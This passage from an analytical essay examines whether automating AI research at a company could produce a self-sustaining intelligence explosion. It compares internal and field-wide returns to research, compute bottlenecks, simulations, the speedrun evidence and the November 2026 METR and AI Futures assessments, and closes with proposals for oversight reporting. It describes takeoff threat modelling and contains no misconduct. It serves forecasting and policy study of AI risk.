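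change in ln(g_A) = (λ − β) × g_A + φ × g_B = −0.4 × g_A + 0.3

If automation at first makes progress ten times as fast, g_A is 6 and the right-hand side is −2.1, so progress slows sharply. It settles at 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 a year, only a quarter faster than before automation. A forecaster who used the measured 1.2 as the internal return would expect progress to keep speeding up.

Even with the slowdown, these numbers imply that efficiency grows about 28-fold in the first year, compared with 1.8-fold in a year before automation. The internal r determines whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, but the size of the initial jump matters just as much in the first months.

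The argument assumes that the company has already used what outsiders know. A real company might not have, and AI researchers could search decades of papers for methods that nobody at the company had tried. This catch-up would add to the initial jump without raising r.

### Doing the outsiders' research

The reply is that an automated workforce doesn't have to wait for outsiders' ideas. If it can do any kind of AI research, it can also do the kind that universities and other companies used to supply. The field-wide r then applies, but the company has to use its own resources for research it once got free.

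How much this slows progress depends on the size of the AI workforce. Suppose the company's pace is proportional to own effort^0.3 × outside effort^0.5, and β is 0.5. The return is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 on its own effort and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 on both together, as before. Outsiders do ten times as much research as the company did before automation, and continue at that level. The company divides its AI researchers between its own projects and the outsiders' kind of research to make progress as fast as possible.

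| AI workforce, as a multiple of the company's original effort | Share doing the outsiders' kind of research | Gain in pace, own projects only | Gain in pace, best division | r at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.6 |
| 17 | 40% | 2.3-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 100 | 59% | 4.0-fold | 8.0-fold | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 7.9-fold | 47-fold | 1.6 |

A small AI workforce does best by borrowing outside ideas, and its r is the internal value. As the workforce outgrows the outside field, r rises toward the field-wide value. It passes 1 when the company has about 1.7 times as many AI researchers as there are researchers outside.

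A company could reach the bottom row quickly if AI systems became expert researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least 2 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number an AI system uses to do a researcher's daily work.

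But outsiders also supply the chips used to test their ideas. A company that did research like *Cautious Weight Decay* itself would have to run the experiments on its own fixed stock of hardware. It would also have to run the projects that failed, whereas a company that borrows ideas can wait and pick the successful ones. And the AI would have to come up with new ideas, while the isolated agents tested so far have mostly found new uses for known ones.

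### Rivals that speed up together

A third possibility is that several companies automate research at about the same time and keep learning from one another through papers, departing staff or study of each other's products. The outside knowledge available to each company then also grows faster, and its borrowing keeps pace with its own research.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when this kind of combined loop accelerates progress in a 2026 paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the method starts with a square table with a row and a column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage by which the output of new improvements in one technology rises when another technology improves by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the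 network amplifies an improvement passing around it, is greater than 1.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to sectors such as software and hardware, but the same calculation works for two companies. With the earlier numbers, a 1 percent improvement in a company's own efficiency raises its output of improvements by 1 − β + λ = 0.6 percent. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in its rival's efficiency adds 0.64 percent, the value of φ that produced the earlier inflow. For two identical companies, the dominant eigenvalue is

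0.6 + √(0.64 × 0.64) = 1.24

The two companies can accelerate together, though neither could alone. If each kept half of its ideas secret, the cross terms would fall to 0.32 and the eigenvalue to 0.92, which is too low for them to accelerate. A loop between companies also needs ideas to travel in both directions. If one company learned from the other but shared nothing back, one cross term would be zero and the eigenvalue would be only 0.6.

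Ideas also have to spread between companies fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If efficiency triples every year, a four-month lag means a 1.4-fold difference in efficiency. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lag would mean a 39-fold difference, and a company four months behind would have few ideas useful to the leader. The third case therefore requires rivals to stay close to one another, and a small early lead could turn it into the first case.

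Davidson and colleagues' method can also include loops through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops' contributions add to that of the software loop, so a software loop that is too weak by itself could still contribute to an accelerating economy. That acceleration would not be a software-driven takeoff and would probably be slower than one, because companies need time to build chip factories and data centers.

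### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They estimate the third factor at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and the computing power used to train them, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points and a doubling adds about 4.5.

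They set the first factor, r, to 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a 1 percent gain in efficiency has to raise research effort by at least 1 percent. That gain adds only 0.065 points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent (1 / 0.065).

They have almost no direct evidence on whether it does. As a rough check, they note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up programming at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4) / 16, or about 9 percent per point, so the loop falls short.

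The required gain depends directly on r, because it equals 1 / (6.5 × r).

| Return to research (r) | Gain in research effort needed per point | Relative to the estimated 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 3.0 times |
| 1.0 | 15% | 1.8 times |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.2 times |
| 1.8 | 9% | Equal |

The estimate that r is 1 mixes the case of an isolated company with that of the whole field. The rate of progress is measured from language models trained by many organizations, while the growth of effort is measured from staff at leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips. If the internal return is 0.6, an isolated company needs about three times as much help from AI as the estimate suggests. If the field-wide return is 1.5, the field is close to the threshold, but only if researchers everywhere get as much help from AI as Anthropic's staff report.

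The current gain could be lower or higher than 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures staff productivity, not the productivity of research as a whole. If staff supply a third of research effort and computing power the rest, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3) = 1.6, or about 3 percent a point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 percent, but the recent gain would be 17 percent a point, above the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

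### Limited computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a software-driven takeoff would expand only the workforce. Ho and Whitfill correct for this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI, described earlier, gives staff a weight of 0.33 in research effort and computing power the rest.

With these weights, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only 26 percent (a factor of 2^0.33). The return that matters for the loop is therefore 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32, about a third of the measured one. Even a field-wide return of 1.6 would fall to 0.53. If this correction is right, it matters more than the choice between internal and field-wide returns.

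More efficient software might make up for the missing chips, since a company that can train a model with half the computation can run twice as many experiments. If experiments could stay the same size, this would restore the return to 0.96. But a company would also use the efficiency gain to train more capable models, and it may need larger experiments to find out what works for them. Chan and colleagues explain that if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, efficiency gains can't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computation needed for both by the same proportion.

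The evidence on this point is contradictory. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 if each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, and rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other. If the relevant input is all research computing, their estimate is 2.58, so extra researchers can easily replace chips. If the relevant input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, their estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which is indistinguishable from 0. In that case, extra AI researchers would add nothing without more computing power.

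The speedrun's experiments are too small to settle the matter. Also, an r calculated from contributors' hours describes a project that was short of labor, while an automated company would have plenty of labor but not enough chips.

### Tadepalli's simulations

Economists' usual model treats all research labor as interchangeable, so that enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides research into many tasks. AI can improve by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks, or by doing more work per chip on tasks it can already do.

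A takeoff requires AI to become both more efficient and capable of more tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, and if it only becomes capable of more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The resulting r is 3.45, comfortably above 1. For efficiency, the calculation is

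r = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and a takeoff occurred in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a takeoff, because the inputs are weak and describe past AI development. The model also leaves out experimental computing power.

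The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. A takeoff never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

The efficiency ratio compares two different groups of people. Half the weight in the 0.92 figure comes from the falling price of running open models, which many companies develop, and half comes from studies of published training methods. The 0.86 figure is the growth of staff at leading laboratories. Tadepalli lists other measures of effort, and using them in the same formula changes the result a lot.

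| Whose effort counts | Growth a year | Efficiency r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading laboratories | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff plus computing power for experiments, at one company | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

Tadepalli's simulations allow effort to grow by 0.64 to 1.15 a year. This range excludes the sector-wide figure, so the 49 percent result doesn't account for uncertainty about where to draw the boundary of the research effort. At Tadepalli's central estimates, the internal return would also fall below 1, too low to sustain a takeoff, if as little as 7 percent of the efficiency growth depended on ideas from outside the leading laboratories.

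Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI has already fully automated AI research and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4, which they get by comparing how fast software improves in a domain with how fast research inputs to that domain grow. Because both figures describe a whole domain, the range is closer to the field-wide return than to the return for a company working alone. It therefore applies better to a workforce that can replace all the domain's researchers, as full automation implies, than to a company that still depends on others.

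Even research within a single domain uses ideas from neighboring ones, and Chan and colleagues warn that leaving out the neighbors' researchers can distort r. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, they take λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But if a third of that λ reflected ideas from adjacent fields that the AI workforce didn't replace, λ would be 0.93, each doubling would take about 5 percent longer than the last, and there would be no takeoff.

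### The speedrun as evidence against a large takeoff

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in an online exchange that the speedrun's history makes a very large improvement in a short time unlikely unless AI researchers work enormously faster than people do, though he attached many caveats. He doubts that today's best models have as much room to improve as the speedrun's original code, which was short and written to be readable rather than fast. That code became fifteen times faster in the early months. He added that if big gains were easy to find, AI companies could triple their efficiency each year with little extra effort. Instead they need about five times as much computing power and three times as much labor every year. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, those figures imply an r of about 0.76.

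One objection was that a 23.5-fold improvement would be a major explosion if it came quickly enough, and Kwa agreed. Another was that any small part of AI training should run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa replied that the 53 optimizations made in the speedrun by then had affected almost every part of a model, from the optimizer to the precision of the arithmetic. He said the speedrun mainly lacks large scale and better data.

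A third objection was that a takeoff doesn't require returns as high as Kwa had assumed. He conceded this too, and suggested that an r above roughly 0.75 might be enough for very fast progress, even if the pace was slowing. If r is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. Efficiency still grows 32-fold in about eight and a half months.

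Kwa's argument is stronger for a company working alone, because the speedrun's contributors got about two thirds of their later gains from imported and adapted ideas and would have progressed more slowly without new imports. But the early burst was mostly catch-up, so the slowdown after it is poor evidence that new ideas get harder to find. The speedrun therefore supports Kwa's doubt that the early burst would be repeated better than it supports any particular value of r.

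### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that gains in efficiency depend on a model's size, whereas all these arguments also assume that the gains are much the same for a tiny model as for a large one. They attribute 88 percent of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with computing power. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

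Such changes can produce measured progress without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, only because developers train them with more computing power each year. It stays at a factor of two when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would credit researchers with steady progress that came from added computing power.

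Some gains depend on scale, which is a separate confound from borrowing and also makes r too high for a takeoff, in which the stock of chips stops growing. The effect could be very large, because the gains that don't depend on scale come to only about 2.6-fold over the eleven years, or 0.09 a year. Tadepalli includes a rate of 0.09 but gives it a weight of only one sixth. Using that rate alone would lower the efficiency r from 1.07 to 0.1.

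That is probably too pessimistic, because a company with a large, fixed stock of chips could still find the next design that works especially well at its scale. It would get the whole benefit at once, but couldn't increase it by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected computing power to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for ways to use a fixed amount better.

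The speedrun shows that this kind of search can work, since its contributors have kept improving efficiency on fixed hardware. But many of the ideas came from outsiders, who had often developed them for larger models. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, that outside research couldn't scale up either.

Muon's adoption for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's, is the best evidence that gains can also transfer from the speedrun to larger models. But Muon is a single case, and not a typical one because it is the speedrun's most celebrated invention, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Many later records consist of code and settings that suit one model on one kind of chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that although new hardware and models keep creating opportunities for such optimizations, the gains from them always have a ceiling.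 For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed.

AI agents may reach these ceilings early, because they do best on problems with quick, clear tests. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, making that process free would only double the efficiency of training. A laboratory would see rapid progress for a while and could mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

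### The November 2026 assessments

Two assessments from November 2026 rely on newer evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

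The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the same month. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

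Both findings make it more likely that companies will soon automate much of their research, but neither headline figure separates a company's internal gains from borrowed ones. The doubled pace of improvement in Anthropic's models reflects every source of improvement, including new papers, rivals' methods and extra chips. METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speedup concerns who or what did the additional work, not where the ideas came from. An AI agent that finds a method in a paper and makes it work in Anthropic's code speeds up research, but the company still depends on whoever wrote the paper. The same limitation applies to an Anthropic figure cited by Chan and colleagues, which shows that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

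A faster pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. In the example of the isolated company, suppose AI help doubled the growth of efficiency from 0.6 to 1.2 a year. If the AI workforce then grew in step with efficiency, the growth rate would start to fall with an internal r of 0.6 and keep rising with an internal r of 1.2. The two cases would look the same on the day of the doubling. To tell them apart, an outside evaluator would have to track the growth rate for months afterward and allow for any new chips.

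Comparing companies could help in the meantime. If rivals without equally good AI sped up as much as Anthropic over the same months, shared ideas or growing computing power would be a likely explanation. If only Anthropic sped up, its own AI would be the more likely cause. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor, and what fraction of research contributions AI produces. To separate internal from borrowed progress, companies would also have to report where the idea behind each major gain came from and when it became available outside the company.
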